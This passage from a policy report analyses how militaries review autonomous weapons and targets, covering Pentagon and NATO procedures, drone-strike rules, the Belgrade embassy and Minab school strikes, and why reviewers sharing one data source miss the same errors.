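Some defence ministries also consult ethics panels, which advise on policy and have no power over particular weapons. France's Defence Ethics Committee has 18 civilian and military members. In an opinion published in April 2021, it advised France to renounce "fully autonomous" weapons, which could change their own rules for engaging targets and act without any assessment by human commanders. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons on conditions, including that commanders set the limits of the mission and the machine cannot change those limits by itself.

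The advice to renounce fully autonomous weapons changed little, because the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, had already ruled them out in 2019. France also gave up little by renouncing them, since few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders. The acceptance of partial autonomy probably had more influence, because it gave the ministry an ethical basis for continuing to develop weapons such as the munition over the valley. French diplomats in Geneva made a similar distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons.

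The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel, which includes officials, academics and people from industry, advised on the ethical principles that the ministry published in June 2022. It is hard to tell which parts of the principles the panel changed. The panel does not approve policies or weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to widen the panel's role and be more open about its work.

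An American example suggests how this kind of advice can have practical effects. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted five principles the next year. One of them, "governable", requires the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 directive then made the principles part of the senior review, so officials must now verify that a weapon with AI follows them, and a weapon that doesn't could be stopped.

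Following such principles is harder than stating them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI", which grew out of the principles. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten cannot represent the hundreds under way, but a reviewer should find such gaps before a system is fielded.

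### Software that changes after approval

Even a thorough review covers only the version of a weapon that exists at the time. If the enemy starts to use decoys, engineers may retrain the munition on new images, and the new version may recognise trucks differently from the one the officials approved.

The directive requires tests of later changes to a weapon, and a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. But it does not define "substantially", and the service that wants the update is usually the first to judge whether a change qualifies. The directive also relies on monitoring, but three of the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require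 the defence secretary to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI.

A stricter remedy is to approve one version of the software for listed targets and surroundings. Any change to how the weapon recognises targets would require new tests, and any addition to the list would require new approval. The department could build on rules for military software that took effect in September 2026. Under those rules, a person must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers must record which AI models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

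Most of the cost of a review comes from testing. To be 95% confident that a weapon makes a certain mistake less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent, realistic trials in which it never makes that mistake. For a limit of 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If engineers update the software every month and testers repeat the trials for each version, even the 1% limit requires about 3,600 trials a year. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

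Delaying a change can also be dangerous, because the old version may have a fault that the change fixes, such as mistaking trucks for launchers. A sensible exception would let engineers install a change immediately and test it afterwards if it only narrows what the weapon may attack.

### Targeting software outside the review

The senior review covers only weapons, so a program that recommends targets can reach thousands of users without it. Article 36 is broader because it covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that states should review decision-support systems on this basis. States can interpret the phrase more narrowly, and no outside body checks their interpretation.

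CSIS has proposed treating targeting software as a weapon. If the Pentagon did so, someone would have to measure the error rate of a program's recommendations before officers relied on them, and review the program again after a major update. That would be an improvement, given how much a ranked list can influence what an analyst sees.

Deciding which systems to review is difficult. CSIS's wording is broad enough to include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 378 as the number of AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. Many have nothing to do with targets, but three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not study even a quarter of them closely and would end up signing summaries instead.

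A narrower rule would work better. The Pentagon could require review of software that nominates or ranks targets, matches weapons to them or estimates civilian harm, and assign that review to a panel like the working group. The three senior officials would review only software that can start an attack without an operator. Reviewers should also test the software together with its users, since software that is right 95% of the time may be safe only if the analyst checks its output.

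The Pentagon lacks the staff for even this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The forum where Pentagon offices discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

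### Lawful weapons and unlawful attacks

A review that finds a weapon lawful in normal use does not make every attack with it lawful. Reviewers might approve a munition for open desert, and a commander might then send it over a road crowded with refugees. Directive 3000.09 directs commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval, but the officials who granted the approval will not be present when commanders use them.

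One remedy is to build the conditions into the weapon. The launch screen could display the approved surroundings and targets, and the software could refuse a search area that includes a refugee camp or a hospital on the no-strike list. But if the software always refused, an enemy could park a launcher beside the hospital and fire from there in safety. Commanders would therefore want an override, and each use of it should require a name and a written reason. If overrides became routine, the refusal would no longer protect civilians, so someone above the commander would need to count them. These measures would not restrain a government that intends to attack civilians.

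### Officials who judge their own programmes

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees early testing of autonomous weapons and is also one of the three officials who approve them for development. The under secretary for acquisition, who is responsible for buying weapons, helps decide whether they are ready for use. Both know the subject well but have reasons to want the programmes to succeed.

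This problem has recently got worse. The Pentagon's chief AI office, which has a seat on the working group, used to report to the deputy secretary. GAO reports that in August 2025 the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The office's representative may now have to tell a superior that a weapon the superior favours isn't ready.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses weapons in realistic conditions, is better placed to disagree. The office has a seat on the working group but no vote on approval. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, which it could hardly do with a third of its current funding.

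The most direct remedy is to require the test director's written agreement before fielding, and to publish or send to Congress any case in which the department goes ahead without it. A few cleared outsiders, including a doctor and a specialist in civilian harm, could also join the working group. This would delay some urgently needed weapons. Testers can also be too cautious, because people tend to blame them for a weapon that fails but seldom for one that arrives late. Outsiders with security clearances are scarce, and many have worked for the companies that build the weapons.

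### Secrecy and waivers

There are good reasons to keep the details of a review secret. If an enemy learned that the munition confuses launchers with a certain kind of truck, it would use those trucks as decoys. But secrecy also hides weak reviews, because outsiders can't tell whether an approval took an afternoon or a year.

The Pentagon could publish each year how many weapons it reviewed, approved, refused and exempted by waiver, without naming any of them. Very small numbers might give clues about a particular programme, but publishing them a year or two later would largely prevent this. The defence committees could receive the full files, though they would need staff who can understand them, and legislators who object to what they read may be unable to explain why in public.

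Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. Some form of waiver is defensible, because soldiers under attack from a new kind of drone may die while officials wait for a test report. But the directive does not define "urgent military need" or set an end date for a waiver, so a weapon that entered service in an emergency could remain in use for years without the senior review.

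Waivers should therefore expire, perhaps after 90 days, and cover only one operation. The Pentagon has a precedent in the counter-drone memorandum, which already allows approvals with a time limit. Officials would have to complete the normal review in that time, using the weapon's performance in combat as evidence. If they did not finish, or found a serious fault, crews in the middle of a campaign would lose a weapon they had come to rely on. Commanders would press hard for a renewal, and the deputy secretary who decides on it should have to tell Congress how many people the weapon had killed by mistake.

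## Panels that review a target before a strike

Officials who approve a munition for open desert do not know which buildings commanders will later attack with it. Targeting boards, which are panels of officers and specialists at a military headquarters, check those buildings before a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) are two detailed public accounts of how these boards should work, though a headquarters at war may do things differently. The Pentagon has since revised *Joint Publication 3-60* without publishing the new text.

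### How a joint targeting board works

The commanders of the land, sea, air and special operations forces can nominate targets, as can national agencies and the joint commander's own staff. A validation board then decides whether a proposed target belongs on the target list. In NATO, the joint commander chairs this board or delegates that role, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Next, a coordination board ranks the valid targets and fits them into each force's plans. In American doctrine, its chair is normally the deputy commander, the head of operations or the commander of one of the forces.

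The coordination board is mostly a planning meeting. The sample agenda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff begins with progress over the past 24 hours and the commander's intent for the next 72. It then covers each force's plans for the next day and ends with approval of the target list. The agenda has no separate item for law or civilian harm, and under the doctrine, staff are supposed to settle most disputes before the meeting. The substantive checking of individual targets therefore happens earlier, during vetting and validation.

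In vetting, American intelligence agencies check whether a target's file describes it correctly. The agencies include at least the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and those that intercept communications and analyse satellite images. Vetting is optional because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander requests it for targets that staff could easily have mischaracterised or that may have civilian uses. This is sensible, but it depends on someone already suspecting a problem. If a file wrongly describes a clinic as a barracks, the commander may see no reason to request vetting.

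The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. According to the doctrine, they are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty of a strike, "not to reduce or share in the risk". This makes it harder for a commander to blame the agencies later. NATO leaves vetting to its member states and relies on its own accuracy check by intelligence staff at a higher command.

The other specialists contribute different kinds of knowledge:

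- The legal adviser reviews the choice of target and of force, and knows what agreements with the host country allow.
- The weapons specialist works out how many of a given weapon the strike needs. These estimates hold only for the conditions assumed, and do not cover whether the aircraft will survive the flight.
- The political adviser can warn that a lawful strike would bring a neighbouring government into the war.
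- Civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites.
- The National Security Agency estimates what intelligence a strike would cost, since destroying a radio mast also silences anyone whom analysts were listening to.

NATO also requires a gender adviser, who considers how a strike would affect women, men, boys and girls differently. The United States entered a formal reservation to this requirement, saying that review by intelligence, operations and legal staff was enough. The adviser might know that women and girls walk to a well beside the target at dawn. A good civil affairs officer might know it too, so having somebody on the panel with this knowledge is more important than which post they hold.

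The joint commander makes the final decision on the target list, so the boards are advisory. But the commander may delegate approval to the coordination board. In that case, the chair should sign as the person who decides, or it will be unclear who answers for the strike.

The doctrine also reminds commanders that removing one target from a list can make strikes on the rest ineffective. For example, some communications networks keep working if one relay survives. But this reminder also puts pressure on a lone objector, who must argue against the whole plan.

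### What an ally can veto

Countries that lend forces to a NATO operation keep control over how those forces are used. Each can appoint a national representative, who can veto the country's participation in a strike. Soldiers have long called this representative the "red card holder", although NATO dropped the term from its doctrine in 2021. Countries also set their own limits on collateral damage, and the representative must refer any target above the limit to the national capital.

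If a Belgian representative vetoes a target, the commander may still be able to give it to another country's aircraft. An ally can stop the attack only if nobody else is able or willing to carry it out. This happens more easily than it might seem, because NATO lacks some of the automated tools needed to prepare a strike and relies on member states for collateral damage estimates, precise coordinates and the choice of munition.

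Allies can also disagree about the law, so two legal advisers on the same board could agree on every fact and still give their commanders different answers. Suppose an enemy puts a command post in a hospital that still treats patients. Under NATO's text, the hospital keeps its protected status while it provides treatment. The United States rejects this, arguing that an enemy could then protect any command post by keeping a ward open. The objection has force, but even on the American view, the harm to patients would count in the proportionality judgement, and an attacker would normally have to warn the hospital before attacking it.

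NATO's coordination board can include a representative of the host nation, the country where the fighting takes place. Even without one, the board must consider the host nation's views and let it give or withhold consent.

### When there are only minutes

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance and allows hours or days for review. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or come within reach during the current day's operations, and may allow only minutes.

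Even a fast strike can follow a long review. Staff may have studied a mobile launcher for weeks and planned to attack it the next time it crosses a certain bridge. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this an "on-call" target. Review is harder for an unanticipated target, which is on no list, because reviewers have no earlier work to build on.

American doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "fix" step, staff identify the target and locate it precisely. In the "target" step, operations staff first validate the target. This step also includes the collateral damage estimate and the approval to attack. The crew keeps checking until it releases the weapon.

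| Check | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Analysts build a full file | Required, but often with less detail |
| Vetting by national agencies | If the commander asks | Rarely possible in minutes |
| Validation | A board | Operations staff on duty |
| Collateral damage estimate | Full method | Required, but sometimes a quick verbal estimate |
| Legal advice | The adviser can study the file | The adviser must be within reach |
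| Coordination board | Reviews the list | Not involved |
| Approval | Joint commander or delegate | Whoever holds authority for that kind of strike |

Urgent strikes still go through the main formal checks, but fewer people carry them out and they have less evidence. In NATO, the cell that runs an urgent strike must include at least experts in firepower, intelligence and targeting. Lawyers and political advisers must be available in time but need not be in the cell. A lawyer who joins by telephone may therefore depend on a description from someone who already wants to strike. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, American doctrine allows "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

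Commanders make more decisions in advance for urgent targets. NATO prepares a table of urgent target types, which shows who may approve an attack on each and how much collateral damage is acceptable. Part of the review therefore covers a type of target instead of a particular one, as it does when a commander sets the target profile of a loitering munition. Staff filling in the table may imagine an enemy leader in a car on an empty road. If he is at a wedding when he is found, the limit on collateral damage will protect the guests only if someone notices them.

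### An attack through a satellite network

A board that covers several kinds of warfare is most useful when an attack has no blast. Suppose enemy drone crews communicate through a commercial satellite network. An air planner proposes bombing the ground station, but families live next door. A cyber team proposes disabling the crews' modems with a false software update instead. A collateral damage estimate based on blast and fragments would be zero for the cyber attack, because nothing would explode.

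But the update would reach every modem on that part of the network. One belongs to a rural clinic that uses it to call ambulances, and another to a dam whose operators use it to open the floodgates remotely. Both are hundreds of kilometres away, in a neutral country. The air planner would have no reason to look there, because planners usually look within a circle around the point of impact. A space officer could find out who else uses the satellite, and a cyber specialist could say whether the update can be limited to the enemy's modems. The board could then narrow the attack or reject it.

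Russia disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. This also cut the manufacturer Enercon's remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, that had nothing to do with the war. The harm was limited because the turbines kept running.

Secrecy makes this kind of review difficult. Allies keep control of their cyber weapons, and NATO acknowledges that its staff may know little about how a member state has planned an attack. The state must provide the minimum information needed for a legal review, but that may not be enough to judge how far the effects could spread through connected systems, which NATO considers the key risk. The state could help by sending the board a technical expert whose answers would be recorded. States will resist this for their best cyber weapons, because a weapon may stop working once its method leaks.

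### Strikes outside war zones

For some strikes, the United States has used a panel whose members come from well beyond the military. In May 2013 the Obama administration set rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", the places where it considered itself at war. It released a redacted version of the rules in 2016, when litigation could have forced their disclosure.

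Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the department that proposed a target was the first to judge whether it was lawful. For military proposals, the Department of Defense's *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations* describes three linked reviews: a legal review led by the department's general counsel, a policy review led by its policy office, and an operational review. Senior officials from other departments then considered the proposal. If they all agreed, the head of the proposing department could approve it. If they did not, or if the target was an American, the president decided.

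This is an unusually good rule for handling disagreement. No official could block a strike, but any of them could send it to the president, so their doubts had a practical effect and one identifiable person was still responsible for the decision. But officials who keep forcing the president to decide may become unpopular, so some may approve strikes they have doubts about.

The guidance also required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be killed or injured, as the Associated Press (2016) reported. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) objected that, despite its procedures, the text gave no new insight into what intelligence a decision to kill required. This is a serious gap in the public text, because five departments could all be nearly certain after reading the same informant's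 report.

Each new president since then has changed the rules. In his first term President Trump replaced the guidance with his own (White House, 2017). The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* finds that these rules gave the heads of agencies the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out strikes, and let the president quickly give them more freedom. In October 2022 President Biden tightened the rules again. According to Kokotakis (2023), the new rules required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed.

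Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his own first term, according to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed oversight of airstrikes and raids. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the change also widened the range of people commanders may target.

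A defence official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. The official said military leaders blamed the earlier system for slow responses to targets that might soon disappear. Speed is a reasonable concern, but a designation establishes only that the government regards a person or group as terrorist. It doesn't settle what the panel considered, such as whether the man in a car is the designated person and whether his children are with him.

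### Teams to reduce civilian harm

In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved an action plan to reduce the harm American operations do to civilians. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the regional commands. It also called for teams that include engineers and experts on cities, who would tell commanders how an attack might affect services such as the water supply. To reduce the misidentification of targets, the plan also addressed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

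Such teams could give a targeting board information it often lacks about harm outside the blast area, such as harm to patients whose ventilators depend on a distant power station. They could also provide a person, often missing from these boards, whose main job is to ask what the attack will do to civilians while most of the other members are trying to make it succeed. The teams advised commanders and could not veto a strike, so their influence depended on when they saw the file and whether the commander wanted their advice.

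They had less than three years to show results. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of these efforts and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". The article is openly critical of him and gives no figures, so it is better evidence that the efforts were cut than of how much. CBS News reports that top military lawyers were also fired in February 2025. The firings did not remove the legal adviser from any board, but young lawyers have probably noticed them and may be more reluctant to object to a strike.

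The written doctrine, by contrast, has gained new material on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg News found it in the unpublished April 2026 edition, and a Joint Staff spokesperson called it one of the edition's key updates. Better doctrine may help, but somebody still has to find out who lives beside the target, and a busy operations officer is unlikely to do this as well as a specialist.

### Whether panels change strikes

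Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2018) illustrate how a review can change a strike without stopping it. The file on an enemy headquarters gives a casualty estimate that appears to be 250 by day and 12 at night, and the slide adds the restriction "Night time attack only". This restriction cuts the expected casualties by 95%. The file is a classroom example, so it cannot show how often real boards do this.

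Evidence from real operations is mostly anecdotal. By one officer's account, a lawyer's objection stopped a drone strike on Mullah Omar in 2001. The complaint that White House approval was too slow is indirect evidence that review prevents some strikes, since some targets escape during the delay, but it does not show that these were the strikes that most needed stopping.

Better evidence is scarce for several reasons. The files are secret, and a cancelled strike leaves no damage for journalists to investigate. Staff also settle most problems informally before the coordination board meets, so its minutes might show that it approved every target, even if a lawyer had persuaded planners to drop ten the day before. Officers may also stop proposing targets that they expect a panel to reject.

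A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. If a board rejects 1% of targets, it may be approving them with little scrutiny, or officers may bring it only strong cases because they respect it. Comparing presidents doesn't help much either, because the rules changed at the same time as the wars, the enemies and the number of strikes.

A better test would be to mix files with deliberate flaws into a board's work during an exercise, say 20 among 400 real ones. A board that found 15 would be doing something useful, and one that found 3 would not, whatever its refusal rate. Forces could also record each change to a proposed strike, the reason for it, and the name of whoever asked for it. NATO's strategic board can already send targets back for more work to the unit that proposed them, so NATO could at least count how often this happens. Officers in a busy headquarters would dislike the extra paperwork,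 and some would probably record trivial changes to look careful.

### Better judgement or borrowed legitimacy

Some critics think panels mainly make killings look respectable. The ACLU argues that presidents have blurred legal limits into policies they can change at will. Biden's rules support part of this criticism. They came out of what the White House (2022) called an extensive review by several departments, but his successor cancelled them in January 2025, within two weeks of taking office. A review that exists only as policy gives people little lasting protection, even if it works well for a time.

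Dorsey argues that people underestimate the risks of software because a human checks its output. If so, a weak panel could be worse than none, since it might encourage an armed force to use software it would otherwise distrust.

The case for panels is that several kinds of knowledge are better than one. The satellite example strongly supports this, because the air planner could not have discovered the clinic however careful they were. Having to explain a target to people outside one's own branch also exposes weak reasoning, if those people have time to read the file.

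Both sides can be right about the same panel. It might save many lives by choosing a better hour and a smaller bomb, while also making a campaign that it was never asked to question look carefully considered. Panels work within aims that political leaders have already set. If a president has publicly promised to kill someone, or the aircraft are already in the air, the members also know what answer their superiors want. A panel is more likely to improve the decision if it sees the target before the commander is committed, and if the commander must give written reasons for overruling an objection.

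Governments often defend a disputed strike by saying that lawyers reviewed it. The public learns little from this, because the lawyers may have advised against the strike or seen a file that did not mention the families in the target building. A government that wanted the review to support its defence could disclose, once secrecy rules allowed, what evidence the panel saw and what the panel changed.

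## Why several reviewers can miss the same error

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to State Department testimony published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people. The crew hit the building they had been ordered to attack. Several offices had reviewed it as a target, and none had noticed that it was an embassy.

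NATO meant to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the war effort. The headquarters stood about 300 metres from the Chinese embassy, which NATO bombed instead. The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) records what its director, George Tenet, told a House committee in July 1999 about how the mistake happened.

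### How the embassy passed every check

Intelligence officers had a street address for the directorate but needed coordinates. One of them looked for the address on three maps, two commercial ones from 1989 and 1996 and an American government one from 1997. None marked the directorate or showed the embassy in the right place. The officer then used a technique that soldiers learn for estimating a distant object's position from points they can already identify. The estimate is too rough for bombing, and the officer chose the wrong building.

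The CIA discussed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file therefore did not indicate that the location was an estimate. Reviewers at the US military's European command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates in the file with those an analyst had put into a database, a check that Tenet called circular because it could not reveal a mistake in the original location.

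Staff also searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave the old site, about four miles away. The collateral damage estimate therefore included nothing sensitive in the area, and satellite images showed no flag or seal on the building.

The reviewers' reliance on the same faulty data explains why the search for protected places missed the embassy, since nobody could have found it by searching those databases again. It explains the original error less well. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, Hamre (1999), told the same committee that the senior officers who approved targets did not normally question where a target was. They asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target and what destroying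 it would achieve, and they got those answers right. Few of the many people who reviewed the strike checked the target's location.

Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described how it was determined. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient belief for the Pentagon.

American officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address. But nobody consulted those people or entered the address in the databases. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, so embassies got little attention. Reviewers nevertheless relied on these databases to identify sites that should not be attacked.

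One officer did raise a doubt. He had heard about the proposal by chance and remembered reading, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found evidence that he was right, but he left for training without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he reached another, the aircraft was on its way. Officers in Europe say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

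This officer had a separate source, his own memory, and it was enough to reveal the error. But his doubt never reached a manager senior enough to stop the strike.

China rejected the American explanation, The Independent reported, and the testimony comes from the government that dropped the bombs. It is still fairly credible, because much of its detail is embarrassing to the people who gave it. Hamre's claim that the system worked for 99.9% of targets deserves more caution. He based it on one such mistake in about 900 targets, but investigators had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage.

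### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the nearly finished report until after the elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Most of the public information about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

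The death tolls differ mainly because early figures were too high. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths at one point, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 168 at another. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which reports this breakdown, had identified 157 dead by name by October, including 123 children. Its count of children may be slightly higher than the prosecutor's count of pupils because it includes everyone aged 13 or under.

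Two other figures are misleading. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites state media for a count of 168 children and 14 teachers, but 168 seems to be the early total, not the number of children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 178 deaths for two strikes, including 22 in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

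The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that US records still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into the Maven targeting platform under its old label, and the platform included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

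The same officials blame haste. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school. Cuts had reduced the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten people to one, and planners had not involved the team. Such reviews were optional, though they had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who argue that the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. It is unclear whether the programme would have saved this school.

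A more serious allegation is that commanders knew their information was old. CNN reported in July, in a story that KEYT carried, that the databases contained warnings about severely outdated intelligence on Iranian targets and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency". Two of CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the allegation.

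Accounts also differ on what planners thought they were attacking. In March one person told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN-appointed experts concluded the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The outdated label is the best-supported explanation, but several news organisations may have heard it from the same few officials, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

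The UN experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. In their view, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the United States acted recklessly because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. These are the conclusions of an investigative body, not a court, and the State Department rejects them.

### What part AI played

Officials involved in the inquiry say some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Early in the inquiry, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model was to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped identify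 points of interest through Maven but did not directly create targets.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, which is compatible with the officials' account. People left the wrong label in the database, and no public evidence suggests that software invented it. But Maven let staff process the label much faster, and some of them apparently took the absence of an alert as a sign that someone or something had checked it. They may have treated the software as an extra reviewer, although nobody had assigned it to check the label.

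Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried, that the function has already caught some anomalies. But it can only compare information it has access to, so it might still have missed the 2019 note if nobody had connected the system that held it.

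Minab resembles Belgrade in that the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays that staff throughout the process were highly confident that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. Nobody warned the officers who approved the Belgrade strike that the location was doubtful. If CNN's sources are right, though, the Minab commanders were warned about the age of their data and decided to go ahead. Adding reviewers does little to fix that, because the commander can override them too.

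### How much another reviewer helps

Suppose three reviewers examine a target that forces should not attack, and each has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This reasoning makes a long chain of approvals look safe.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a source they all use, such as a database, misleads all three. The chance that everyone misses the problem becomes:

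s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Here s is the chance that the shared source misleads everyone, m is each reviewer's own chance of a miss, and n is the number of reviewers. With three reviewers, the chance that all of them miss the error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times the risk if their errors were independent.

Two more reviewers who use the same source reduce the risk only from 5.1% to 5.0%, because they remove almost all of the independent errors but not the shared one. Adding a fourth reviewer with a separate source instead reduces the risk to 0.051 × 0.2, or about 1%, even if this person misses 20% of bad targets, twice as many as each of the others.

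| Reviewers | Bad targets that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, with fully independent errors | 1 |
| Three, with a 5% chance of a shared error | 51 |
| Five, with the same chance of a shared error | 50 |
| Three as before, plus one with a separate source | 10 |

The last result holds only if the two sources are independent. A second database may have copied its entries from the first. If it contains the same mistake half the time, the fourth reviewer reduces the risk to about 3%, not 1%.

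Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If the fourth reviewer wrongly questions 5% of valid targets, a force that plans 1,000 strikes in a day must resolve about 50 extra cases. This extra work is modest when the targets are buildings that planners have had months to study.

The same exercises with planted flaws that would test a targeting board could also measure how often reviewers miss the same flaw. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws independently, both should miss the same flaw about 1% of the time. If both miss it 6% of the time, their errors have a common cause, and the exercise organisers should look for it. The percentages here are invented, and armed forces publish no real ones.

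### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for deciding in groups in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, and each is more likely than not to be right. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

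Panel members err independently if, once it is known whether a target is lawful, learning that one member misjudged it makes it no more likely that another did. Members of a targeting panel rarely meet this condition because they read the same file. If the file misleads everyone in 5% of cases, the majority can be right in at most 95% of cases, even on a panel of a thousand members.

Shared sources matter even for panels that only advise. If five officers all read the same paragraph in the same file, their agreement is little more than one piece of evidence for the strike, but a commander who hears them agree may count it as five.

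Panel members can also influence each other. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines was the same length as another, after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never got them wrong. Participants conformed much less when one other person gave the right answer.

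Asch's participants were strangers answering a simple question with nothing at stake. Professional officers have a duty to give honest advice, so they might resist group pressure better. But they often judge blurred images rather than clear lines, and the person they disagree with may write their next appraisal. If a general opens a meeting by calling a building an obvious command post, a captain who had doubts may keep quiet, and the general may take the silence as agreement.

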